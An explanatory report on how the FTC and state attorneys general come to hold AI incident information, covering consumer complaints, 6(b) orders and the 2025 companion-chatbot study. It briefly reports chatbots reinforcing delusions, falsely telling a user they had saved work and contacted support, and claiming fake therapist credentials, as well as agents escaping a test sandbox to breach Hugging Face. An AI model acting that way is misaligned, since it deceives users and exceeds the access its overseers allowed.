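# Consumer protection agencies and attorneys general as receivers of AI incident information

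## How consumer protection enforcers come to hold information about AI harm

Consumer protection law in the United States forbids businesses from deceiving customers or injuring them unfairly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and each state's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces a state version. Much of what American government learns about AI incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) comes through these offices. Hardly any statute gives them the job of collecting this information. They are de facto receivers who get it while deciding whom to investigate and sue.

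In aviation, by contrast, a pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976, and the report goes to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, is not allowed to ask NASA who wrote the report, and it offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days. The pilots' association AOPA explains that a federal rule also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

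When a parent complains to the state attorney general that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice, the office's lawyers can open an investigation based on the complaint. The parent risks little by complaining, though they don't know how often the chatbot has given other children the same answer or whether the company's testers saw it before launch. The company may well know both, but it also knows that the office asking can sue it.

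### The enforcers and their two tests

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to keep competition fair and in 1938 gave it the power to act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (Solove and Hartzog, 2014, *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*). *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) reports that state attorneys general took up consumer protection in the late 1960s and 1970s, when they set up consumer divisions and pressed legislatures for statutes modelled on the federal one. Voters elect the attorney general in forty-three states, and many attorneys general hope for higher office, so they tend to worry about what worries their constituents. Their priorities can also change quickly. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats gained attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech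 Policy Roundup*).

The *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. Material means likely to affect what that consumer buys or does. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was misled. Small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. When a company aims its product at a particular group, such as children, the FTC judges the claim from the standpoint of an ordinary member of that group. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material.

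A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, whose test Congress later wrote into the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. The statement cites a 1973 case about free sample razor blades distributed in a way that let small children get them. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count as substantial injury, but a small harm to many people can, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC also weighs the injury against the burdens of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

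State laws mostly follow these tests, but Citron notes that some are broader, banning unfair practices without requiring proof that consumers were harmed, and others are narrower, banning only deception. States can also fine a company for a first violation of the broad prohibition, whereas the FTC generally cannot unless the company has also broken an earlier order or a more specific rule. When Citron wrote, California could seek $2,500 for each violation and Illinois $50,000.

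An invented case shows how the tests work. A company sells a homework chatbot and writes "safe for kids" on the download page. An eleven-year-old asks it for a science experiment, follows its instructions to mix two cleaning products, breathes the fumes and spends a night in hospital.

Deception looks like the easier charge. The company made an express safety claim to parents who had good reason to believe it, and a line in the terms of service admitting that answers may be wrong would probably not undo that claim. Without the slogan, the case would be harder. The enforcer might argue that selling a homework helper for children implies that it is fit for children, since the 1983 statement treats a sale as an implied promise of fitness, or that the company knew of the fault and kept silent.

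The hospital stay is a substantial injury, so the dispute over unfairness would be about the other two parts of the test. The company would argue that the bottles carry warnings, that a parent could have supervised, and that the chatbot helps thousands of children with fractions. The enforcer would answer that an eleven-year-old cannot be expected to second-guess a tutor, and that blocking such instructions would have cost little. The company's engineers know whether that claim about cost is true, but the family does not.

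The tests also limit which incidents an enforcer has reason to care about. Suppose the child's mother walks in before anything goes into the bucket. A safety engineer would want a record of that near miss as much as of the hospital case. An enforcer could perhaps treat it as a significant risk of harm, but the family may never file a complaint. If the chatbot had only frightened the child, the incident would ordinarily fall outside the federal unfairness standard.

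### Four routes into the enforcer's files

The first route is the complaint, a message that a consumer voluntarily sends to the FTC or an attorney general. (Lawyers use the same word for the document that opens a lawsuit.) Enforcers depend on complaints more than their powers might suggest. Solove and Hartzog write that the FTC, with its small staff and budget, often has to rely on consumers, the press and companies' own disclosures to learn of possible wrongdoing.

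The second route is a 6(b) order, which the FTC's commissioners initiate. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets them compel a company to answer written questions, even for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. In September 2025 they voted 3–0 to send such orders to seven companies that run companion chatbots. A recipient can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the order. According to an FTC memo on its powers (FTC, 2025), a company that ignores the order receives a notice of default and, after thirty days, faces a penalty for each further day it fails to comply.

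The law firm DLA Piper tells its clients in *AI companion bots* (2025) that the FTC does not use companies' answers to 6(b) orders for law enforcement, though a study can influence later cases. The FTC's memo contains no such assurance, and it lists 6(b) orders among the agency's investigative powers. A cautious company lawyer would draft the answers as if an enforcement attorney might read them.

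The civil investigative demand is an enforcement tool that compels a company to hand over documents, testify or answer questions in writing in an investigation that may lead to a lawsuit. The press often calls it a subpoena, but the FTC's consumer protection bureau may not use ordinary subpoenas in these investigations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the Commission first passes a resolution authorising compulsion, and a single commissioner can then issue the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

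Attorneys general can also issue demands, and the legal threshold for doing so is low. Citron quotes the Supreme Court's 1950 standard, under which an agency may investigate on mere suspicion of a violation, or "even just because it wants assurance" that there is none. Some states can also send demands to people who are not suspects but probably have relevant information. In a multistate investigation, several attorneys general send similar requests and share the responses under agreements with each other, so many offices can receive one company's answers. The public usually doesn't see the requests or the responses. FTC investigations are generally non-public, although the agency may confirm one that its target has already disclosed.

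An enforcer's last step is to sue. The FTC can do so once it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. The company must then respond in court, where it may have to surrender evidence. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). A lawsuit makes the enforcer's allegations public, often for the first time. The evidence rarely becomes fully public, because most cases settle, and a company can settle with the FTC without admitting liability.

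### Why the role fell to them

Consumer protection enforcers come to hold information about AI harm partly because their statutes are broad. In 1914, Congress declined to list every unfair practice because that would have been "an endless task", and enforcers have since applied the general wording to telemarketing, spyware and now chatbots without amendment. FTC commissioner Mark Meador, in a statement on the 2025 orders that DLA Piper reproduces, called chatbots products like any other, whose sellers must obey consumer protection law. The statutes also give enforcers compulsory powers, so an attorney general who reads about a chatbot in the news can demand the company's records without waiting for a new law.

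Enforcers also come to hold this information because no other body has the job of collecting it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that as of September 2026 Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or saying how companies should report one and who should investigate, and the White House's framework for advanced models contained no process for public incident reports. California, New York and Illinois require reports, but only from developers of the most powerful models and only for a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".

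Some bills in Congress would change this. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to report incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. According to the announcement, carried by the Gladewater Mirror, the country had no clear and formal mechanism for learning when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports, but it had not had a hearing by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, still considered the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. For attorneys general, the more important detail in Saxena's account is that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on how companies build AI models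 but leave general consumer protection statutes in place. The complaints and demands would therefore continue even if Congress took over frontier safety on those terms.

Privacy offers a precedent. In the 1990s the United States had no general privacy statute, and the FTC at first encouraged companies to regulate themselves. Companies published privacy policies, and the FTC began treating violations of those policies as deceptive practices. Solove and Hartzog counted just over 170 privacy complaints that the agency brought between 1997 and early 2014, about ten a year, with a privacy division of some 45 people. Nearly all ended in settlement, and many of the orders carried obligations lasting twenty years. Lawyers for other companies studied each settlement for clues to what the FTC would tolerate. Solove and Hartzog therefore argued that the settlements worked like judge-made law and had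 made the FTC the de facto data protection authority. *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman 2021) likewise describes the reforms in FTC settlements as de facto regulation that shapes corporate practice nationwide. Solove and Hartzog also cite critics who thought the cases came almost at random and gave companies little guidance.

The attorneys general sometimes went further than the FTC. The FTC dropped its inquiry into DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people across the web with cookies, because the company had broken no promise. Citron writes that ten attorneys general sued anyway, arguing that tracking people without clear notice was itself unfair. DoubleClick agreed to adopt a privacy policy, let users opt out and undergo annual audits for three years.

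The privacy precedent supports the claim that these offices can become the main regulators of a technology without anyone planning it, but it is weaker evidence that they will be well informed. An agency that brings ten cases a year gains close knowledge of ten companies. Anyone can compare a public privacy policy with a website's behaviour, whereas the evidence of a chatbot's failure is in a private conversation and the company's own logs. Even in privacy, states supplemented case-by-case enforcement with laws requiring companies to give notice of data breaches.

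### Four questions for any receiver

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries along seven dimensions, from the policy goal to what happens after a report arrives. That framework suits someone designing a new system. Four simpler questions are mostly enough to describe consumer protection enforcers, which were not set up to collect AI incident reports.

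Consumer protection most readily covers harm that products do to the people who use them. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The victim was another company and one of the models involved was unreleased, so no customer had a reason to complain. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that even the state reporting laws arguably did not apply to the incident.

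How much detail an enforcer receives depends on the source. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts wanted to know how strong the isolation had been, what instructions the agents had received and how long OpenAI took to notice. OpenAI's voluntary summary left such questions open. A parent who files a complaint cannot answer them, but an enforcer can put them directly to the company in a civil investigative demand.

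FTC staff often need years to turn companies' answers to 6(b) orders into a published report, and by then the companies may have replaced the models they described. Pilots, by comparison, must report an incident within ten days if they want immunity.

A source that reports candidly may reveal facts that count against it. In aviation, limited-use protection reduces this risk by restricting the use of a safety report to punish whoever made it. The FTC Act has a loosely similar provision, which shields certain firms from liability when they voluntarily tell the agency about suspected fraud or pass on consumer complaints. The FTC's memo gives internet service providers and consumer reporting agencies as examples of these firms. The provision seems better suited to reports about others than to reports about a firm's own conduct. An AI company that comes forward may end up worse off than a silent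 competitor. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that volunteer information will draw more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

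## Consumer complaints about chatbots

A consumer risks less by complaining than a company does by admitting an incident. The mother in the homework-chatbot example can describe the night in hospital on ReportFraud.ftc.gov, the FTC's public reporting site, but the agency may not learn much from her account.

### From the web form to Consumer Sentinel

The complaint form suits fraud best. It has fields for the name of the business, how the contact began, and whether and how the person paid, plus a box for describing what happened, but none for the model or the conversation log. A Utah woman's complaint from March 2025, reprinted in Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*, shows how poorly a chatbot fits the form. She reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. The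 record, which reads like a call-taker's notes, adds that she came into contact with ChatGPT through her computer, had paid nothing and could not find a phone number for the company.

Her report then went into Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's database of consumer reports. Sentinel also takes in reports from nearly 180 outside sources, including other government agencies and companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Only law enforcement agencies can search it, according to Data-Z, a statistics site. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that 32 agencies joined in 2025. Everyone else can see the totals the FTC publishes but must request the complaints themselves under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

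The FTC does not verify the reports. It sorts them into 29 top categories. Several of the released complaints about OpenAI end with the label "Other-Other Update", apparently a catch-all. The FTC purges reports once they are more than five years old. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earliest complaints about it will start being purged in late 2027.

Nobody is required to answer or investigate a complaint. Juliana Henderson, an FTC spokesperson, said in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses them to decide where to investigate and to warn the public about fraud trends. She did not say whether complaints were being used in any investigation of an AI company.

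The public counts of AI complaints come from journalists' records requests, and they are very small compared with the number of reports in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network. FedScoop's request in September 2025 produced about 200 complaints against OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, while Sentinel received 6.5 million reports in 2024. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud that year, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025), and $15.9 billion in 2025. Fraud reports rose by almost half a million in 2025, according to *Nearly $16 billion lost to fraud in 2025, FTC senior official testifies* (Weingarten, 2026). The FTC counted more than a million reports of imposter scams alone.

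### What ChatGPT users told the FTC

WIRED made the widest request for complaints, and reported in October 2025 that the FTC had released 200 that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems, such as subscriptions that people could not cancel. In seven, people alleged that the chatbot had brought on delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Gizmodo asked for one year of complaints and received 93. The two releases overlap, so adding them together would count some complaints twice.

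Gizmodo printed eight complaints from February to July 2025, at least six of which describe psychological harm. A Virginia resident in their early sixties wrote that over several weeks ChatGPT had produced stories of murder investigations, surveillance and a plot to assassinate them. When they asked whether any of it was real, the chatbot either said yes or answered in poetic language that seemed to confirm it. They had been awake for more than 24 hours and feared for their life. A Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure had asked ChatGPT to save writing about their illness. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely assured them that it had saved the work and contacted human support.

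The complainants wanted different things. The Virginia resident asked for a full investigation of their conversation logs, a call from a human at OpenAI, a written acknowledgement of harm, and money. A Florida user asked the FTC to push for clear warnings about psychological risk and for "ethical boundaries for emotionally immersive AI". The Utah mother wanted someone to stop the advice. A customer service department would normally handle much of this, and some of these people turned to the FTC after failing to reach one.

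Complaints also describe physical harm and data loss. Gizmodo's batch includes reports of a dog that fell ill after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding instructions, and of skin burns from advice on cleaning a washing machine. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), which contains the released texts, includes a report from a user in Taiwan who ran a command from ChatGPT and lost the contents of several storage drives, including evidence for a lawsuit. Others objected when OpenAI withdrew older models in August 2025. One person, who said that a psychiatrist had seen improvement with the help of the model GPT-4o, reported uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat after losing access to it. This person blamed OpenAI for taking away the kind of simulated intimacy that the Florida user had complained about, so an enforcer who acted on only one of these complaints might make the other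 problem worse.

Some entries are not AI incidents. One person lost more than 8,000 (the text gives no currency) to a fake job scheme on a website with "openai" in its address. Others complained about cryptocurrency services they had confused with xAI. One message is a follow-up from someone who never received a confirmation number for an earlier complaint, so even a careful count of complaints may not match the number of people who complained.

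Evidence for the complaints is thin, partly because people may delete their chats after a bad experience. One parent wrote that, during a conversation about their own child's funeral, ChatGPT had brought up a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent deleted every conversation and the app, keeping only screenshots. Other complainants attached links to their chats, but the FTC redacted links and names before releasing the file, so readers can't use the links to check the accounts. FTC staff can presumably still open them. Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the complaints.

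Several complainants also offered the chatbot's statements as proof. One said that ChatGPT had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings. Another, who accused OpenAI of stealing their ideas, reported that three versions of the model had "independently confirmed the theft". A chatbot can produce a confession because the user pressed for one, and it has no special access to OpenAI's data practices. One complaint from Washington state was submitted as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", and parts of it read as though a chatbot had drafted them. An investigator would have to separate what happened to the user from ChatGPT's later explanation, which is hard to do from the complaint alone.

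### Complaints that advocacy groups write

Advocacy groups also file complaints with the FTC, but theirs resemble investigative reports, with exhibits, legal argument and a list of requested remedies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a policy group, filed one about OpenAI in March 2023. In that complaint, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), CAIDP raised concerns about bias, privacy, public safety and deception. It used OpenAI's own research papers and system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model) to argue that the company had released GPT-4 knowing the risks. CAIDP asked for an investigation and a halt to further commercial releases. Fortune (2023) reported that the European consumer organisation BEUC called for European investigations at the same time.

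In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, described in FedScoop's *FTC investigating OpenAI for possible 'reputational harm' caused by ChatGPT*. CAIDP presents this as the result of its complaint. The timing is consistent with that, but the FTC had other sources. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, referred to reports of defamatory statements and of people's sensitive information appearing in answers to strangers. Michigan Public (2023) adds that the demand cited a bug that OpenAI had disclosed that March and that let some users see other people's chat histories. The FTC did not order the halt that CAIDP had requested.

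In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth advocacy groups accused Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) records that Replika's website promotes the app as "The AI companion who cares". The FTC sent orders to seven chatbot companies in September 2025, but Luka is not on the list of recipients in Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*.

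In June 2025, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) went to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Almost two dozen groups signed the complaint, according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*. They argued that "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio claimed credentials they did not have and promised confidentiality, and that the companies were enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine. The groups could document the characters' responses without access to company records, because anyone can open a chatbot and ask whether it has a licence.

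About two months later, on August 18, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, with civil investigative demands. Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children* describes allegations similar to those in the June complaint. They concerned invented credentials and promises of confidentiality from companies that logged the conversations. The similarity does not prove that Paxton acted because of the complaint, but sending the same file to more than fifty enforcers greatly improves the odds that one of them will use it.

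In 2023 and 2025 the groups complained about conduct that outsiders could see in published documents or in a chat window. Their complaints gave enforcers a legal theory and saved them some research. Enforcers still had to use their demands for information to find out how many users had believed the fake therapists and what happened to those users.

### State forms and the Texas law

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, required the attorney general to go beyond a general complaint form and put an AI complaint mechanism online by September 1, 2026, although it excuses state agencies from duties the legislature has not funded. The Act defines consumers as residents acting as individuals or households, which excludes employees harmed by an AI system at work.

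As of June 2026, the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directed people with AI complaints to the Privacy form, which also covers data breaches. The office asks for the business's address, transaction dates and amounts, and any steps the person has taken to resolve the problem. People can also upload up to ten files, including screenshots and recordings, which are more useful for a chatbot incident than the other information requested. They receive a reference number, but the office warns that this does not mean it has opened a case and that they may never hear from it again.

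Complaints in Texas are also open to the public. The attorney general's office tells people to leave out their date of birth and account numbers, but someone who reports a psychotic episode has to describe it. The people whose reports would be most valuable therefore give up the most privacy by filing them.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, even a single online complaint alleging a violation of the state's AI law allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand. The attorney general can use it to request information about the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, its performance metrics and known limitations, and the safeguards and monitoring in place after release. The law refers only to a "high-level description" of the purpose, safeguards and monitoring, but the attorney general can also request other documents reasonably necessary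 to the investigation.

If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to fix it. The company can then avoid a lawsuit by giving the office a written statement, with supporting documents, of how it fixed the violation. Enforcers could learn a good deal from these statements, which would explain both the fault and the repair. However, the law's ban on encouraging self-harm, violence or crime covers only systems that *intentionally* aim to do so, and probably doesn't cover a chatbot that reinforces a delusion because of poor design. The person affected would have to rely on the ordinary law against deceptive practices.

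A second Texas law, *S.B. No. 1964*, deals with AI in state and local government. It too requires an AI complaint page on the attorney general's website. A copy of each complaint must go to the state's information technology department, and the complainant can ask that department for an explanation. By November 30 of each even-numbered year, the attorney general must give the legislature a summary of the complaints, their resolutions and any enforcement. The first summary was due on November 30, 2026. The law on private companies contains no similar duty to publish figures.

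*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes one reporting portal for all fifty states, perhaps under the National Association of Attorneys General. It would use standard questions and invite good and neutral experiences as well as bad ones. Frazier concedes that the people who write in may not resemble the public, and that someone would have to screen out fake reports. Inviting positive reports would not make the sample representative, since people with unremarkable experiences would still not write in. The standard questions seem more useful than the invitation, because requesting the product, the model and a copy of the chat would improve every complaint collected.

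### What complaint numbers can show

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo reported that the FTC had received 93 complaints about it in a year, which works out at one complaint for every 7.5 million users. That figure says almost nothing about how often ChatGPT harms people. The number of complaints *C* about some harm is roughly

*C* = *U* × *h* × *n* × *r*

where *U* is the number of users, *h* the share of them who suffer the harm, *n* the share of those who notice it and connect it to the chatbot, and *r* the share of those who then tell the enforcer. Sentinel supplies only *C*.

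The same number of complaints can result from very different amounts of harm. If a hypothetical product with 50 million users harms one user in 100,000, half of those harmed notice, and 4 percent of those who notice complain, the enforcer receives ten complaints. If the product instead harms one user in 10,000, a tenth of those harmed notice, and 2 percent of those who notice complain, the enforcer still receives ten, although ten times as many people were harmed. Complaints can also jump even if the product hasn't changed, because a newspaper article told readers where to complain.

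Small values of *r* are realistic. Keith Anderson, an FTC economist, found in a 2021 study that fewer than 5 percent of people who experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites that study. The rate for chatbot harm could be even lower, because people may not notice such harm as readily as fraud victims notice missing money.

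*Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026) attempts a systematic analysis without government data. It takes posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit with more than eight million members and separates complaints from other posts using a topic model, software that groups texts by the words they share. A researcher can then calculate what share of the posts are complaints. The number of posts is the wrong denominator for measuring harm, since people who post about ChatGPT are hardly typical of its users, but the share could show whether complaints rise after a new release.

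The share of people who notice a harm, *n*, is the hardest to increase. When people are unlikely to notice a harm, a lack of complaints is not evidence of safety. Someone in the middle of a delusion doesn't recognize it as one, and the complaint in the Utah case came from the user's mother. The Florida user complained only after concluding that the relationship had been synthetic. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool may never learn that the tool exists.

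Complaints are better at revealing that a kind of harm exists. A handful of detailed accounts from unconnected people can justify asking questions, even if some turn out to be wrong. The reports from Utah, Pennsylvania, Washington and Virginia reached the FTC in March and April 2025, before Rolling Stone and the New York Times published long accounts of chatbot-related delusions in May and June. The complaints did not depend on any company agreeing to disclose anything. But they were a few entries among millions in a database that the FTC organises around fraud, and the public learned of them only because reporters specifically asked for complaints about ChatGPT.

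Even an enforcer who spotted the pattern would still need to see the conversations. A company can often match a complaint to an account and the chat behind it, so companies' own complaint records, which the FTC asked about in its 2025 orders, could answer many questions that Sentinel data doesn't.

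## The FTC's 2025 orders to seven companion chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to hand over their complaint files, safety tests, internal research and warnings from employees. The agency was studying the industry, but parts of its order resemble an incident report form.

The FTC announced that it had sent the orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders reached six corporate groups. All three sitting commissioners voted to issue them.

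Press reports and a lawsuit appear to have prompted the study. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which authorised the orders, cites media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking their effects on children. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the death of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, whose conversations with ChatGPT are the subject of a lawsuit. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) expresses concern about reports that employees had warned their companies about the risks to young users. None of the three documents mentions the complaints in Consumer Sentinel, although those from Utah, Virginia and elsewhere had been there since the spring. FTC staff may have read them without citing them.

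### What the companies had to hand over

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 questions, which the agency calls specifications. Each company had 45 days after delivery to respond, which put the deadline in late October unless staff granted more time. Within 14 days, a company also had to tell staff which questions it could not answer and who held the missing information. An official who had prepared or supervised the response had to swear to it. Most questions cover the period from January 1, 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to the day the company finishes complying.

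The FTC defined AI companions broadly, as generative AI programs that can simulate human-like communication by offering, for example, emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. ChatGPT fits that definition, as would a homework chatbot.

The orders define harm even more loosely. A "Negative Impact" is "any actual or potential adverse effect" that relates "in whole or in part" to a product's outputs, usage, design or software architecture. This goes well beyond the law the FTC enforces, since a teenager's sleepless night after a chatbot's cruel reply would count as an adverse effect but ordinarily not as substantial injury. Because it includes potential effects, the definition also covers dangerous advice that a user read and ignored.

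Companies cannot easily avoid questions about a problem by declining to call it a harm. Most of the specifications on harm also cover "Common Complaint Topics", the ten most frequent complaint subjects, excluding technical glitches and anything the company already treats as a negative impact. A rare but serious problem might not be among those ten.

Specification 12 covers the period before release. For the original product and each materially different update, the company must describe which negative impacts it looked for, which metrics and thresholds it used, and which safeguards it considered. It must also explain any decision to reject a safeguard and give the job title of whoever approved the release. These answers would help anyone investigating an accident, since a rejected safeguard suggests that the company had anticipated the problem.

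Specifications 13 and 14 cover the period after release. The FTC asked how each company detects harm, whether through automated classifiers, human reviewers or a complaint system. It also asked which safeguards the company had tested, with what results, and which it had adopted, removed or rejected.

Specification 15(d) comes closest to an incident register. For each output the company has associated with a negative impact or a common complaint topic, and each user message that breaks its rules, the company must show the date, the user's age group, the type of harm, any action or penalty, and the safeguards it introduced in response. The request has no time limit. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the rule-breaking messages alone could fill an enormous table. The FTC encouraged recipients to discuss narrowing the requests with its lawyers, and this one seems a likely candidate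 for narrowing, so the companies may have filed much less than the text requires.

Specification 17 required companies to report monthly counts of complaints about outputs, broken down by topic and age group, with separate monthly counts of those they had escalated, investigated or resolved. They also had to state how many reports indicated that a minor had suffered or might suffer a negative impact. The FTC demanded the complaints themselves on a long list of subjects, with identifying details removed. It also demanded all documents about concerns raised by employees, agents or contractors, including the company's analysis and any safeguards it had considered. Holyoak's worry about ignored warnings probably prompted that last demand.

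Specification 19 requests research on any link between the product and harm, again without a time limit. Research includes A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a feature, and outside studies the company has read. For each project, the company must give the dates, the people responsible, the number and ages of the subjects, the method, the findings and any recommendations. The request also covers research on how long people chat, so FTC staff could check whether a feature that kept teenagers talking also made them worse off.

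Specification 8 of the order also required companies to report monthly active users by age group. Consumer Sentinel lacks user numbers, which the FTC needs to turn complaint counts into rates. Suppose one company has 400,000 teenage users and receives 80 complaints about self-harm in a month, while another has 4 million and receives 200. The smaller company's rate is four times as high, at 2 per 10,000 users against 0.5. The FTC also asked how users complain, which helps because the smaller company's complaint button might just be easier to find. The companies' automated monitoring may also pick up harm that users never noticed or reported.

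### An invented incident in the files

A fourteen-year-old signs up for a companion app and says she is nineteen. In February 2025 she tells one of its characters that she has been skipping lunch. The character praises her discipline and, over several evenings, suggests lower and lower calorie targets. Her father finds the chats in March and writes to the company, where a support worker files his message under "inappropriate content" and forwards it to the safety team. A contractor who reviews chats had warned that team in January that characters were encouraging extreme diets. The company adds a filter in April.

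Under specification 15(d), the company's entry might look like this:

| Information required | Company's answer |
|---|---|
| Date of the output | Five dates in February 2025 |
| User's age group | Young adult (18 to 24) |
| Type of harm | Eating disorders |
| Action or penalty | None |
| Safeguards introduced | Diet filter, April 2025 |

The age group is wrong because it comes from the sign-up form. It would be right only if someone had connected the father's message to the girl's account. If nobody at the company had linked the chats to a harm, there would be no entry at all, because 15(d) covers only outputs that the company has linked to one. A company that monitors its product carefully therefore has more to report than one that doesn't.

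Under specification 17, the company would count the father's message four times: among the March complaints about outputs, the escalated complaints, the complaints about minors and the reports of possible harm to a minor. The company must also hand over the message, without names, and the contractor's warning. The warning is the most valuable item for an enforcer because it shows that the company knew about the diets a month before the girl's chats.

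The FTC would still not learn how ill the girl became, and the company probably doesn't know either. Specification 15(d) does not clearly require the company to submit the chat itself. The order also does not require a common case number, so FTC staff might not realise that the entry about a young adult and the complaint about a fourteen-year-old describe the same person.

### What the order leaves out

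The FTC asked companies for their own assessments of severity but gave them no scale. It also let them sort complaints into their existing categories. One company's "inappropriate content" category might therefore include cases that another files under "eating disorders", and FTC staff would have to reconcile the categories before comparing the two companies.

Some near misses fall outside 15(d). The FTC defines an output as something the product communicates to a user, so a dangerous reply that a filter blocks does not count. The company might mention it when describing its monitoring, but probably as part of a total. Users outside the United States, such as the complainant from Taiwan, do not count either.

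In their answers, companies must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and young adults, but may group everyone aged 25 or older together. In a February 2026 letter to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the FTC to widen its review to older adults and people with disabilities, pointing out that its own resolution had named the elderly as a vulnerable group. They described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who suffered fatal injuries on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. The companies could count a user his age in the same group as a 30-year-old. The senators also asked the FTC to brief the committee's staff by February 27.

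Once a company has fully complied with the order, it has no duty to report later incidents to the FTC. If an update in 2026 disabled the diet filter and another girl received the same advice, the FTC would learn of it only through a complaint, a news story or a new order. Companies outside the seven, such as Anthropic, did not have to file anything.

### Who else may see the answers

The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form. That promise is based on sections 6(f) and 21 of the FTC Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 46*, which contains section 6, bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information.

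Section 21 (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2* of the U.S. Code) sets out the procedure. If the FTC decides that a document a company has marked confidential does not qualify for protection, it must give the company at least ten days' notice before disclosing it. The company can then ask a federal court to block disclosure, and the FTC must wait until the court has ruled on any request for a stay.

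If either house of Congress or a committee requests a company's confidential answers, the FTC may provide them but must immediately tell the company about the request. Section 6(f) also lets the FTC share confidential information with federal and state law enforcement officers who certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes. A state attorney general could therefore ask the FTC for a company's answers without sending the company a separate demand.

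Because this is a study, one of the protections against disclosure is also weaker. Section 21 exempts material from mandatory public disclosure if the FTC collects it in an investigation of possible legal violations. Answers to a study without that purpose do not qualify, so a company would have to rely on the rules for confidential business information. Those rules would probably protect revenue figures and test methods. They would be less likely to protect a father's complaint about diet advice, which is hard to describe as a trade secret, although privacy exemptions might still cover parts of it.

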